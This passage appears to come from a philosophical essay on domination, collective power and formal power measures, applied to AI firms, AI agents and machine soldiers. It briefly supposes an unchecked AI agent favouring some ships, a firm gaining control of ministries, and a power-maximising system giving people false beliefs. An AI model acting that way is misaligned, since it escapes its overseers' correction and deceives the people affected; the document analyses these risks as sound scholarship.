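The philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, takes his model from ancient Rome, where the *dominus* was a slave's master. Even if a kindly master let a slave do as he pleased all his life, the Romans considered the slave unfree, because he could do so only with his master's permission.

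In Pettit's account, one agent *interferes* in another's choice by removing an option, replacing it (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A person is dominated in a choice if someone else has the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Domination becomes clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as speaking, moving house or entering contracts. People have enough protection in these choices if they pass what Pettit calls the eyeball test, meaning they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

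Pettit's modern example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets her say what she likes at election time. Suppose a threat from him would raise the chance that she stays silent from 10% to 95%. On Dahl's measure, he has a power of 0.85 over her whether or not he ever makes the threat. For domination, Pettit also requires that only the employer's own will keeps him from firing her. If employment law reliably protected her, he would no longer dominate her in this choice.

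Pettit thinks the employer dominates the worker only if he knows that he has the means to interfere, though the worker may be dominated without knowing it. So a firm does not yet dominate the country if, like Maisy without the combination to the safe, it has not found the messages that would put it in control of every ministry.

### Actual domination and the chance of it

Some critics object that almost anyone might interfere with us, so any potential coalition would dominate everyone. Pettit answers by distinguishing what is *possible for* an existing agent from the mere *possibility that* some agent will acquire the power to interfere.

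Suppose one firm can cut off a city's electricity at will and has a 1% chance of ever doing so. A second firm has no such control, but has a 1% chance of gaining it and would then certainly use it. The risk of a blackout is 1% in each case. On Pettit's account, though, the city has an additional complaint against the first firm, because it is already under that firm's power. A forecast of how likely AI companies are to harm people would not show this difference.

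Pettit defends the additional complaint against a rival account by Niko Kolodny, who objects mainly to subordination, in which one person ranks as another's inferior. As Pettit describes it, subordination requires the stronger party to use or welcome the power, or the weaker party to submit to it. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that if Torvald were full of goodwill and even regretted his power, Kolodny's complaint would disappear, but Pettit's would remain until the law changed.

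Goodwill is a poor safeguard because Torvald might change his mind, or the owner of an AI company might die and leave it to somebody worse, but this is still an argument about risk. To test the additional complaint, we have to imagine a master who is certain never to interfere and ask whether his slave could still object. Most people would say yes about slavery, but they are less sure about cases that resemble it only in the power involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes critics who imagine a gentle giant, strong enough to overpower everyone around him but sure to leave them alone. If he dominates his neighbours, domination may be too common to be a serious complaint. Pettit can reply that the law and the neighbours' disapproval would normally restrain the giant, but then whether he dominates them depends on those checks rather than on his character.

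### What would check a basketball coach?

The feminist theorist Amy Allen uses a basketball coach as an example of power-over without domination. Suppose a coach decides who plays, tells the players what to practise, and sometimes makes them do things they dislike, all to make them better players. Few people would say that she dominates them, but theorists disagree about what makes her power acceptable.

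For Pettit, the coach's power would be acceptable because something outside her checks it. Perhaps the players can leave, the club can dismiss her, and the courts will punish her if she hits anyone. Social norms and the fear of losing other people's respect can also count as checks, but her own good intentions don't. If she coached in a prison, where nobody could leave or complain, she would have dominating power over the players however well she used it. Pettit uses the traditional word "arbitrary" for such power, but he means that it is unchecked, not that it is unjust. We can therefore find out whether anything checks her power without first deciding whether she is a good coach.

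Frank Lovett, who shares much of Pettit's approach, at first set a lower standard for avoiding domination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his earlier view was that power does not dominate if it is reliably constrained by effective rules that everyone knows. A coach who had to choose her team by a published formula would meet this standard even if the players had no say in the formula. Lovett accepted that apartheid might have ceased to be domination, though not oppression, if its officials had strictly followed explicit rules. This seems reason enough to reject the view. When one group writes rules to keep another down, the rules may make its power more predictable, but the people subject to that power still have no control over it.

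Other theorists ask whose interests the power serves. The encyclopedia places Allen among those who connect domination with people's basic interests, while Cécile Laborde and Ian Shapiro refer to their best interests. On this approach, the coach does not dominate a lazy player by making him train, but she does dominate an injured player by making him play. Nurses and parents, who have great power over the people in their care, do not dominate them when they use it in those people's interests. Pettit, by contrast, has had to accept that even loving parents dominate their children if no laws restrain them. But the interests approach requires somebody to decide what people's interests are, and a coach who was sure that pain builds character could decide that playing while injured was in the player's interests.

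Dorothea Gädeke looks instead at people's standing in society. In the encyclopedia's version of her argument, a man who has just escaped from slavery robs an elderly slave-owner. For a moment, the robber has unchecked power over the slave-owner. But the law treats the robber as property, and everyone else would help recapture him, so he is plausibly still the dominated one. Gädeke concludes that domination requires a social order that gives some people less standing than others, not just an opportunity to interfere.

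The differences between these accounts would matter if the firm came to rule the imaginary country, ruled it well, and could not be removed. Pettit would say that the firm dominated the citizens. On Lovett's earlier view, it might not dominate them if it reliably followed published rules. A theorist who asked only whether the firm served the citizens' interests might not object either.

All states interfere with their citizens by making and enforcing laws. Pettit accepts this power if citizens share control over the state on roughly equal terms, through constitutional limits, elections, and the freedom to challenge decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets. If a state with such controls builds a prison behind someone's house, she has reason to see this as "tough luck" rather than hostility from officials. The firm's subjects would have no such assurance, because even if a bad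 decision were an honest mistake, they could neither rule out ill will nor do anything about it.

A right to leave can be a weak check too. According to the encyclopedia, "labor republicans" argued that workers without land or tools could leave one boss but had to find another. They saw domination in the structure of capitalist society as well as in particular employers. Pettit and Lovett reply that structures make domination possible, but only agents dominate. On either view, a choice among three AI companies gives a customer little protection if she has to use one of them and all three offer the same terms.

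### Lazar on AI as a means of power over people

The philosopher Lazar applies the idea of power-over to AI systems already in use. By "automatic authorities" he means automated computer systems that people use to exercise power over others by determining much of what they may know, what they may have, and what options they face. He describes three ways in which this happens:

- AI systems affect people's interests, as when software helps to decide who gets a loan, a visa or bail.
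- They change people's options. An image generator that refuses to depict a celebrity removes an option from everyone who uses it.
- They influence beliefs and desires through search results, recommendations, advertisements and AI assistants.

He judges how serious such power is by its *degree* (how much it can affect a person), its *scope* (how much of her life it covers) and its *concentration* (how many people are subject to it). AI can increase all three. It can increase degree by making a penalty more certain. Suppose a borrower who misses a car payment faces a $1,000 penalty, but the lender imposes it only one time in ten. The expected cost of missing a payment is $100. If software instead disables the car automatically until she pays, and that also costs her $1,000, the expected cost rises to $1,000. The lender then has far more power over her, even though the penalty is no harsher.

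Lazar's example of concentration is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Previously, an individual could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through the proper legislative and judicial processes. The chief executive of Northpointe, the company behind the program, could influence them by choosing one definition of fairness over another.

Lazar acknowledges that AI also increases power-to, and unevenly, but he sets this aside for two reasons. First, more power to do harmless things is good in itself, so the remaining questions are how to share it fairly and how to keep people from using new abilities to do harm. Second, theories of distributive justice, which concern how a society should share out benefits and burdens, already have the concepts for addressing these questions. Power-over raises a different problem because it threatens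 people's freedom, equality and ability to govern themselves together, even when someone uses it for good ends. We must therefore ask who uses power-over and how, as well as what they use it for.

Lazar's example is contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Apple and Google designed the system that tracing apps depended on, and chose a version that protected privacy but could not supplement the work of human contact tracers. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar objects that public health authorities in democracies should have made that decision, rather than two companies.

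This focus on power-over has three advantages. It explains what could be wrong with an AI company that treats everyone well, which a count of benefits and harms would not. It also makes us say who has power over whom, which prevents us from confusing what a company can get done with what it can make others do. And it shows that people can acquire this kind of power through AI long before machines do most of the work.

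But the concentration argument also has to explain where power over others comes from, and power-to is a large part of the explanation. Suppose the firm's million agents spend a year designing machines that nobody outside the firm has seen. The agents decide no loans and persuade no voters, so the firm would have gained almost nothing on Lazar's three measures. Yet it might be close to running ports and armies without anyone else's help. Someone who watched only for power over people might not notice the danger until the firm put the machines to use.

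Treating power-to as a benefit to share fairly is also not enough. If a tax on the firm gave every citizen a generous income, it might satisfy most standards of distributive justice, but it would not restore the leverage of people whose work the firm no longer needed.

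## Power held by groups and through AI agents

The dockers in the imaginary country have leverage only as a group. If one of them stays at home, the others load the ships without him and the port stays open.

Suppose a country's ruler could not govern if a million people stayed away from work. Whether those people have the power to stop him depends on what we mean by "power". They *could* stop him, in the sense that some combination of actions, one for each person, would bring him down. They may be *able to if organised*, meaning that with a union, a trusted leader or an agreed signal, they would succeed if they wanted to. Or they may be *able to now*, meaning that if enough of them wanted him gone, they would act together and bring him down.

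The fact that people could stop a ruler tells us little, because the same was true of many kings who were never overthrown. Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, accept that the subjects of traditional European monarchies might have controlled their officials by threatening revolution. But the subjects normally had no means of coordinating and so lacked the ability, which is why successful revolutions were rare.

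"If organised" covers different cases. The members of a banned union who still know and trust one another may need only a place to meet, as Ben needs only a piano. They have a general ability but lack the opportunity. A million strangers who have never organised anything have only a capacity, like Clara, who has yet to learn to play, so the ruler has less to fear from them than from the union.

### What each can do and what all can do

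A group can have a power that none of its members has. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) discusses holiday-makers on a beach who can save a drowning swimmer by forming a human chain. They can save him even before the chain has formed, though nobody there could do it alone. Similarly, if a nuclear launch requires three officials to turn their keys at the same instant, only the three together have the power to launch.

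Each member of a group can also be able to do something that the group cannot do together. G. A. Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with one heavy key. Any of them could use it to leave, but the door would then shut for good behind that person, so each is able to leave only if the others stay. Cohen was thinking of workers under capitalism. He allowed that an individual worker might escape by, say, opening a shop, but there are too few such opportunities for all workers to take one. So each might be free to leave the working class while workers as a group were not.

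Suppose the firm in the imaginary country advertises a hundred jobs overseeing its agents, and ten thousand redundant clerks could do them. Any clerk could get one if most of the others didn't apply. If a researcher asked each clerk separately whether she had a way out, all ten thousand might say yes, yet at least 9,900 will stay redundant. A survey of dockers would instead understate their power, because each would truthfully say that he can't close the port, although together they can.

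### The coalition that could always form

If unorganised people can have power together, they might have it over any of us. Critics of Pettit and other "republicans", as philosophers in this tradition call themselves, therefore object that potential coalitions dominate everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keith Dowding named this the coalition problem.

Simpson turned this into a dilemma. A state that can protect citizens from one another can also dominate them, so republicans rely on the people's power to resist it, if necessary by revolution. The people must have this power even before they organise. But if an unorganised public has the power to resist a state, an unorganised crowd also has the power to attack an individual, and perhaps only its members' goodwill holds it back. If unorganised people have no such power, nobody controls the state. Simpson concludes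 that each of us is dominated either way.

Simpson's main example is a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him. At first, one master wants to attack him and the other two refuse to help. The slave clearly depends on the goodwill of those two. Then the hostile master stops wanting to attack him. The slave would still be wise to flatter all three, and Simpson thinks they still dominate him.

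*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) lists Niko Kolodny among the critics who have raised similar points. Kolodny suggested, but did not endorse, a test that republicans might use here. Under this test, someone has the power to interfere with you if she would succeed if she willed it and everyone else's will stayed the same. None of the three kind masters would succeed, because the others would not help. But the same test implies that nobody can save the swimmer and that citizens can't check the state. Simpson therefore adds a test of what a group would achieve if all its members willed to act together. Under that test, the holiday-makers save the swimmer and the citizens restrain the state, but the three masters also overpower the slave.

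### When a crowd is able to act

In an early reply to the coalition problem, List and Pettit argued that a group can dominate only if it is organised enough to count as an agent itself. A company qualifies because it has procedures for reaching decisions and carrying them out. The students in a lecture hall have no such procedures, so they don't dominate their professor even though they could drive her out. But the public isn't an agent of this kind either, so if only organised groups have power, the public has no power to resist the state.

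Lovett and Pettit therefore look for something between a company and a crowd. Their example is a woman who jogs through a park every evening, past houses whose occupants could overpower her if any two joined forces. Even if two neighbours want to overpower her, they can't do it together unless each knows that the other wants to, each knows that the other knows, and both have the same time and place in mind. Sounding out a neighbour is also risky in a healthy society, because he will probably be appalled.

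Lovett and Pettit call a group a "capable" team if it would meet these conditions as soon as its members wanted to act. They describe a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, where all the white customers know that if one of them orders a black customer to leave, the rest will back him up. The white customers have the ability to throw her out, so they dominate her even if none of them orders her to leave.

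Ingham and Lovett make the same point with a game. Suppose it takes two people to stop someone, each person who joins in loses 1, and both gain 10 if they succeed. Each pair of numbers gives the first person's overall gain or loss, then the second person's.

| | Second joins in | Second stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **First joins in** | 9, 9 | −1, 0 |
| **First stays out** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Both join in if each expects the other to, but neither does if each expects the other to stay out, even if the value of success rises from 10 to 1,000. When success is worth 10, someone who thinks the other will join in with probability *p* expects to gain 10*p* − 1 by joining, so she will join only if *p* is above 10%. Raising the value of success lowers that threshold, but never to zero.

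On Ingham and Lovett's definition, a group has an ability only if its members would do what is needed whenever each cared enough about the result. Two people who expect each other to join in therefore have an ability that another two, equally strong and determined, lack because they expect each other to stay out.

This is the better account of what a group is able to do, because that depends on whether its members would manage to coordinate if they wanted to. Simpson assumes in his test that they already will to act by coordinating, which is rather like asking whether Maisy could open her safe if she dialled the right combination. He does say we must first ask whether they could coordinate, but almost any group could in some sense.

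The account also explains how the public might be able to resist its government without being able to attack just anyone. In a healthy democracy, people can expect others to support a protest against an abuse of the constitution but to condemn a proposal to attack a random citizen. So Simpson has not shown that freedom from domination is impossible.

The reply works less well for unpopular citizens, since a crowd that would never turn on a random person may be ready to turn on a member of a despised minority. Lovett and Pettit accept this and think governments should make such crowds harder to form. They also concede that the slave may have good reason to fear his three masters if they could easily reach an understanding, but they deny that the masters dominate him until they have reached it. This is hard to believe if a single conversation would be enough. It would be better to treat a group's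 ability as a matter of degree that depends on how quickly, easily and reliably its members could coordinate.

A government can also take away a group's ability without making any member weaker. In a competitive market, the sellers could raise prices if they all cut production. According to Ingham and Lovett, laws against price-fixing keep the sellers from arranging this but don't make it impossible. A ruler who bans unions and reads everyone's messages similarly keeps his subjects from organizing.

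### Coups and the cooperation of soldiers

Even a ruler's orders have no effect unless enough officials and soldiers carry them out. Each has to guess what the others will do, because a soldier may be in as much danger for obeying a ruler who falls as for disobeying one who survives.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a military coup is more like a coordination game than a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, in which officers back the side they prefer. Officers want to avoid fighting one another and being on the losing side, so each tries to do what he expects the rest to do. Plotters are therefore keen to seize the radio station and announce that they have already won, because the announcement comes true if enough officers believe it.

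Suppose that during a coup, each of an army's 100 battalion commanders will back whichever side he expects most of the others to back. The government survives if they all expect it to, but if a broadcast convinces them that the plotters have won, the plotters win. This happens even though no commander has changed his mind about who should govern and both sides have the same weapons as before. A government can therefore lose control of its army overnight without having done anything new to offend its soldiers.

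### What machine soldiers would change

Now suppose the ruler replaces the 100 battalions with machines that obey whoever holds the command codes. When he orders them to clear a square, nobody has to decide whether to obey or guess what anyone else will do. His specific ability to clear the square, which used to depend on the choices of thousands of soldiers at the moment he gave the order, now depends on whether the machines work and whether he still has the codes. AI workers would change his ability to run ports, tax offices and power stations in the same way.

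A ruler whose soldiers are machines would still need people, at least at first, to make the chips, train the software and repair the machines. But they would have to refuse earlier than a soldier, who can refuse to fire when he sees who is in the square. An engineer who trained the machines three years earlier can't stop them from firing, unless she trained them to reject unlawful orders. In that case the ruler still depends on her choice, and he may try to have the machines retrained.

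Machines would also make the ruler vulnerable in a new way. With human commanders, plotters had to win over most of the 100, or convince them that the others had changed sides. With machines, a thief who stole the codes would take the whole army at once. The ruler would need fewer people's cooperation, but he would not necessarily be safer from a rival inside his palace.

If machines do the work of both the soldiers and the million people who could once have stopped him, those people may have no combination of actions left that would bring him down. In that case, even the weakest of the three claims about them, that they *could* stop him, would be false, and organising would not help them.

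AI surveillance alone would reduce people's power over a ruler less than AI that also ended his need for their work. Surveillance might identify organisers so quickly that nobody dared to trust anyone else, and people could no longer stop the ruler. But he would still need their work, so they could regain that power if they found a safe way to communicate. If he no longer needed their work, safe communication would not be enough.

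### Who has power when an AI agent acts?

The ruler with his command codes is a simple case because one person controls everything. Usually several parties have some control over an AI agent. Suppose the port authority in the imaginary country hires one of the firm's agents to decide the order in which ships unload. The port authority is the agent's user, the firm is its developer, and a separate data-centre company owns the machines the firm runs it on.

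We can test for each party's power by changing what that party wants and seeing whether the order of the ships changes.

- **The user.** If the port authority decides that grain should come first, it tells the agent, and the grain ships unload first. It has power over the order as long as nobody interferes.
- **The developer.** If the firm wants its own chips to come first, it can retrain the agent or change its standing instructions. It would get its way even against the port authority's wishes, at least until somebody noticed and began directing ships by hand.
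- **The owner of the hardware.** The data-centre company can switch off the machines, but it can't move its own cargo to the front of the queue. It can stop the agent but not steer it.
- **The agent.** If the agent developed a tendency to favour some ships, and nobody checked its schedules, those ships would unload first. If staff checked every schedule and could correct it in time, the tendency would make little difference.

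A human scheduler whose work nobody checked would have power over the port, however loyal he was. An agent in the same position poses the same problem for the port authority, even if we decline to call what it has "power" on the grounds that software doesn't want anything. We can ask what would happen if training had given the agent a tendency that nobody intended, without deciding whether it has desires.

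All four may therefore have some power over the same queue of ships. Whose power is greatest depends on which outcome is in dispute, who is on each side, and how soon the others would notice.

The answer also depends on how the user gets the agent. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) compares hosted access, where the provider runs the model, with open weights, which users can download. Hosted access saves the user the cost and trouble of running the model, but she may have little control over updates, and the provider can cut her off. With open weights, she has her own copy of the model, but she needs computing power and engineers to make good use of it. If the port authority ran its own copy on its own machines, neither the firm nor the data-centre company could easily overrule it, though a small port might not be able to afford this.

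### Ten million agents against one million

Sharp and colleagues define agentic inequality as the differences in power and outcomes that may arise because some people have more or better AI agents than others. They compare users on three dimensions:

- **Availability** is whether someone can get and use an agent at all, given its price, the law, and her own language and skills.
- **Quality** covers an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability and behavioural tendencies, and also its access to tools, such as databases and payment systems.
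- **Quantity** is how many agents someone can run.

Sharp and colleagues think that agents differ from earlier technologies because a user can delegate whole tasks to them. Someone who runs a thousand agents is more like an employer than a person with a better tool. Agents may also bargain and compete with one another directly, so a customer whose agent is worse than a company's could get a worse deal from that company.

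One proposal they discuss is "universal basic agency", which would entitle every citizen to an agent good enough to be useful. Suppose the imaginary government adopts a generous version and buys each of its ten million citizens an agent from the firm, equal in quality to the million agents the firm uses itself. The citizens together then have ten times as many agents as the firm.

But the firm's million agents all follow the same orders, while each of the citizens' ten million agents follows a different person's. The citizens' greater numbers therefore help them in a dispute with the firm only if they can coordinate. Sharp and colleagues suggest that widely available agents could make it easier for people to do so. An agent could find other people with the same grievance, ask how many would join a strike, and call it only once enough had promised to take part. The citizens might then be able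 to act together effectively within an afternoon, when organizing a union to do the same would once have taken years.

The firm's advantage over any one citizen may also be smaller than its number of agents suggests. Sharp and colleagues cite research finding that adding agents brings sharply smaller gains when the agents are very alike, because they tend to produce the same results. A million copies of one model may therefore achieve much less than a million people with different ideas. The agents also need access to things the firm doesn't own. If the government controls the customs database and the dockers control the cranes, a million brilliant agents can't unload a ship without their help.

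The three dimensions leave out the firm's control over the citizens' agents, which all run on its machines. The firm could withdraw them, slow them down or change how they behave, and the citizens could do none of these things to the firm's own agents. Sharp and colleagues treat providers' control as one of the forces that shape inequality, not as a dimension of it. That is reasonable for comparing one customer with another, but comparing customers with their supplier also requires asking who could take an agent away or alter it, and how well its user would manage without it. Sharp and colleagues expect poorer people to depend on agents most, because they have fewer alternatives, so poorer people would also suffer most if the firm withdrew the service.

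The citizens could call a general strike through their agents only if the firm kept delivering the messages. They would be safer if they could also organise without the firm, for example through a union with its own telephone list or with open-weight agents on machines the firm could not switch off.

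## Measuring how much power one agent has

The firm in the imaginary country has fewer agents than the citizens do but controls all of its agents, so we can't tell who has more power by counting agents. AI researchers have proposed several ways to quantify power, all based on the idea that an agent has more power the more goals it could achieve from its current position. Barry's decisiveness depends on what an agent actually wants, whereas these measures also cover what it could get if it wanted something else.

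Suppose Dana, an official in that country, has two job offers. Job X would later let her choose to run the ports, the hospitals, the railways or the schools. Job Y would later let her choose to run the army or the courts. Her choice of post would be permanent. Which job gives her more power?

### POWER: the average value of the best option

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They model the world as a Markov decision process, a set of states in which each action leads to a next state with fixed probabilities. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is:

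POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, R) − R(s)]

- **s** is the state the agent is in now.
- **R** is a goal. It gives every state a number, the reward for being there, so R(s) is the reward for being in s.
- **γ**, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now.
- **V(s, R)** is the largest total reward, discounted by γ, that the agent can expect from s if it pursues R as well as possible.
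- **E** is the average over goals, which we draw at random from some chosen distribution D.

Turner and his co-authors subtract R(s) because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The fraction in front converts the total future reward into an average per step.

Because Dana keeps her final post for good, her POWER is the average value of the best post she can reach. Suppose we draw a value between 0 and 1 for each of the six posts, independently and with every value equally likely. The highest of n such draws averages n/(n + 1), so her POWER is 4/5 in job X and 2/3 in job Y.

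If a lottery, rather than Dana, chose among X's four posts, her POWER at X would fall to 1/2, the same as if X led to only one post. All four posts would still be possible, but she could not bring any of them about. POWER therefore measures ability rather than possibility, and it measures specific ability because it starts from the state she is actually in.

The result also depends on which goals we average over. If Dana cares only about running the army, that post is worth 1 to her and the others nothing, so her POWER is 0 in job X and 1 in job Y. Even when we draw the values at random, the best of the six posts is one of Y's a third of the time. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result in X's favour. If a goal favours Y, swapping the values of the army and the courts with those of the ports and the hospitals produces a goal that favours X. So across all the ways of assigning a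 given set of values to the posts, X comes out ahead at least as often as Y.

A more serious problem is that V measures what the agent would achieve by always taking the best action, even if it couldn't know which action that is. As the paper points out, you could choose the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. Maisy can't open the safe because she doesn't know the combination, but her V would be as high as if she knew it.

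In the paper's own example, an agent chooses between two rooms. In the left room, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. The right room has an astronomically large number of actions. Two of them each lead to a different end state, and all the rest lead to a third. If we again draw the end states' values uniformly, POWER is 2/3 in the left room and 3/4 in the right. But an agent that has to learn by experiment would almost certainly never find the two special actions, so the right room is worth only 1/2 to it.

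Turner and colleagues suggest measuring power by the best course of action the agent knows about, rather than the best one possible. An agent can then gain power by learning as well as by moving to a better position. This measure is better for judging the firm, because its agents might learn how to take over the ministries.

### Empowerment: how far actions affect what the agent later perceives

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, measure power without mentioning goals at all. One of their models was "mobility" in board games such as Othello, the number of moves open to a player, which is a good guide to how well placed she is. Their own measure, *empowerment*, is the largest amount of information that an agent could send from its actions, through the world, to its own sensors. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* gives the formula, which in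 simpler notation is:

Empowerment = max I(A; S)

- **A** is a sequence of n actions, starting now.
- **S** is what the agent's sensors register after those n steps.
- **I(A; S)** is the mutual information between them, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The unit is the bit, the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers.
- **max** means that we pick the probabilities of the different action sequences that make I as large as possible.

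If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of end states the agent can reach and tell apart. Dana can reach four posts in job X and two in job Y, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits in job X and log₂ 2 = 1 bit in job Y. Her empowerment in job Y would drop to about half a bit if her choice led to the wrong post 11% of the time, and to zero if a lottery chose her post.

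Empowerment avoids the exercise fallacy because it measures what an agent could do, whether or not the agent does it. Klyubin and colleagues compare measuring it to removing whatever controls the agent and studying the "empty shell" that is left. The action probabilities that give the maximum are used only for measurement, and *Empowerment* (2013) notes that even an agent trying to increase its empowerment would not act on them.

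Like POWER, empowerment can describe specific ability if we calculate it for the agent's present state. Klyubin and his co-authors also define a "context-free" version, which covers a range of starting states but doesn't let the agent adapt its actions to its current state. This version is closer to general ability. Its value is never higher than the average of the scores for the separate states, since an agent that knows which state it is in can choose more suitable actions.

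An effect counts only if the agent's own sensors can register it. Investors who unknowingly put strangers out of work, for example, gain no empowerment from doing so. The effect must also appear within n steps. If a company's training run takes three months, a calculation covering only the next two leaves out everything the new model would let the company do. Turner and his co-authors object that the choice of n is arbitrary, and give an example in which the score depends on whether n is odd or even.

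A more serious problem with leaving out goals is that useless options can count for more than useful ones. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can give her controls that let her achieve any of the four goals, or a board of seven switches that have no effect on any of them. With the board, she can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The useful controls give her only 3.7 bits, so a robot trying to maximise her empowerment would give her the switches. Similarly, a job that let Dana arrange her office furniture in a million ways would give her about 20 bits, ten times as many as job X.

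To test whether empowerment and the ability to achieve goals differ only in contrived cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random worlds in which every outcome was a possible goal, so that no influence was useless. In each world they ranked 50 states by empowerment and by how well a person could achieve her goals from each state. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Empowerment is therefore some guide to what people can achieve, but not a substitute for measuring it.

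### Heitzig and Potham: what a person knows and expects

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, wanted a measure that an AI system could safely try to increase. They bring goals back, and also allow for people's mistakes and ignorance. A person's power in state s is:

W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ

- **g** is a possible goal. Here a goal is simply a set of states, and the person achieves it by reaching any of them.
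- **V(s, g)** is the probability that she would achieve g from s if she pursued it, with a discount for delay.
- **Σ** means that we add up the results for all her possible goals.
- **ζ** (zeta) is a number above 1, usually 2, which gives reliable success more weight.

If Dana can choose among k goals and is sure to achieve whichever she picks, W is log₂ k, so she again has 2 bits in job X and 1 bit in job Y. To see what ζ does, suppose she instead chooses which of two coins to toss, and each side of each coin leads to a different outcome. She can then give any one of the four outcomes a probability of 1/2. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so her power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

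The calculation of V has two stages. The first is to predict what the person would do if she had goal g, given her habits, errors, the social norms she follows and what she expects of others. The second is to work out how likely those actions are to succeed, given how others would really behave. Suppose Dana could have the ports if she applied, but never applies because she wrongly expects the minister to turn her down. The post counts towards her POWER because she could get it by acting differently, but it adds nothing to W.

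One of the paper's examples shows how much knowledge matters. A robot can do task A or task B for a person, who has two buttons. If the robot labels the buttons and she makes no mistakes, she has 1 bit of power. If it doesn't label them, she has to guess, and her chance of getting the task she wants is 1/2. The sum is 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2, so her power is −1 bit, lower than the 0 bits she would have if the robot simply did A whatever she wanted. This seems wrong as a measure of her ability, since she can't get the task of her choice at will in either case. The difference comes from the extra weight that ζ gives to reliable outcomes.

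The same thing can reverse the order of Dana's two jobs. Suppose she must send in one of several application forms, without knowing which form leads to which post:

| | Job X (four posts) | Job Y (two posts) |
|---|---|---|
| POWER, values drawn uniformly | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| POWER, only the army has value | 0 | 1 |
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| W, Dana knows which form is which | 2 bits | 1 bit |
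| W, Dana has to guess | −2 bits | −1 bit |

More options can also reduce a person's power on this measure, because she becomes more likely to choose the wrong one. Suppose her chance of finding the right option among k is 20/(19 + k). She will be right 95% of the time with two options, 53% with nineteen and 17% with a hundred. With ζ = 2, W is 0.9 bits for two options, 2.4 for nineteen and 1.5 for a hundred. Her empowerment, however, would keep rising, reaching 6.6 bits with a hundred options.

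*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), which presents a later version, cites Sen's capability approach as an inspiration and derives much of the formula from axioms. One axiom is that adding a goal the person can't reach should not change her power, and another is that her power in two unconnected situations should add up. The paper also counts her present situation as a goal already achieved, so that nobody's power is below zero.

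W is the most realistic of the three measures, but its accuracy depends on the model of human behaviour it uses. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham warn that an AI system might adopt a convenient but inaccurate model and so overestimate how much power people have. They also found that a system trying to increase people's power might give them false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would lead them to act in ways that left most of them less able to achieve their goals. Pettit counts misrepresenting someone's options as interference, so people's scores could rise because of what he would call a wrong done to them.

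### Why we can't always rank positions without knowing the goals

Dana's preference for the army reversed the order of X and Y. Tarsney examined whether any ranking of positions by power could be independent of the agent's goals.

He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, with points where the agent chooses, points where chance decides, and outcomes at the ends of the branches. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each choice point, which gives each outcome a probability. He calls such a set of probabilities a *lottery*. An agent's power in a given position depends on the range of lotteries it can obtain from that position.

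On the simplest version, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some others too. A job Z that led to all six posts would give Dana more power than X or Y, and Dana would do at least as well in Z whatever the goal. But neither X nor Y gives more power than the other, because each leads to posts the other doesn't.

We can compare more positions if we ignore which outcomes they lead to. If we treat the army and the courts as if they were the ports and the hospitals, X offers everything Y does, so X gives more power. This ranking is less informative about Dana, who may want the army, but it helps predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. Tarsney models ignorance about an agent's goals by assuming that the agent is no more likely to value one outcome than another, and that it might have any goals at all. He proves that such an agent is at least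 as likely to choose X as Y.

He then shows that no ranking can do this for every pair of positions. His example has four possible outcomes. Suppose a draw will decide whether Dana runs the ports, the hospitals, the railways or the schools. In one position, she can veto one post, which leaves each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. In the other, she can promote one post, which gives it a probability of 1/2 and leaves each of the other three with 1/6.

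If Dana would be happy with anything but the railways, she should prefer the veto, which guarantees that she will be happy. Promoting one of the posts she likes would still leave a 1/6 chance of the railways. But if only the hospitals would make her happy, she should prefer to promote them, which gives her a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Which position an agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on whether agents tend to be easy or hard to please, and we can't know that if we know nothing about their goals. So a ranking by power must either leave some pairs of positions unranked or sometimes fail to predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

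We could still calculate POWER for both positions. If we draw the values of the four posts uniformly, it is exactly 0.6 for each position. But if we drew values that made most posts nearly as good as the best one, the veto would have more POWER, and if we drew values that made most of them nearly worthless, promotion would. The result therefore depends partly on what we assume about goals.

The problem shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Suppose job Z gave Dana a 99% chance of getting whichever of the six posts she chose. If she cared only about the army, she would do slightly better in job Y, which guarantees it. But whatever she wanted, her expected loss from choosing Z would be at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas by choosing X over Y she could lose everything she cared about.

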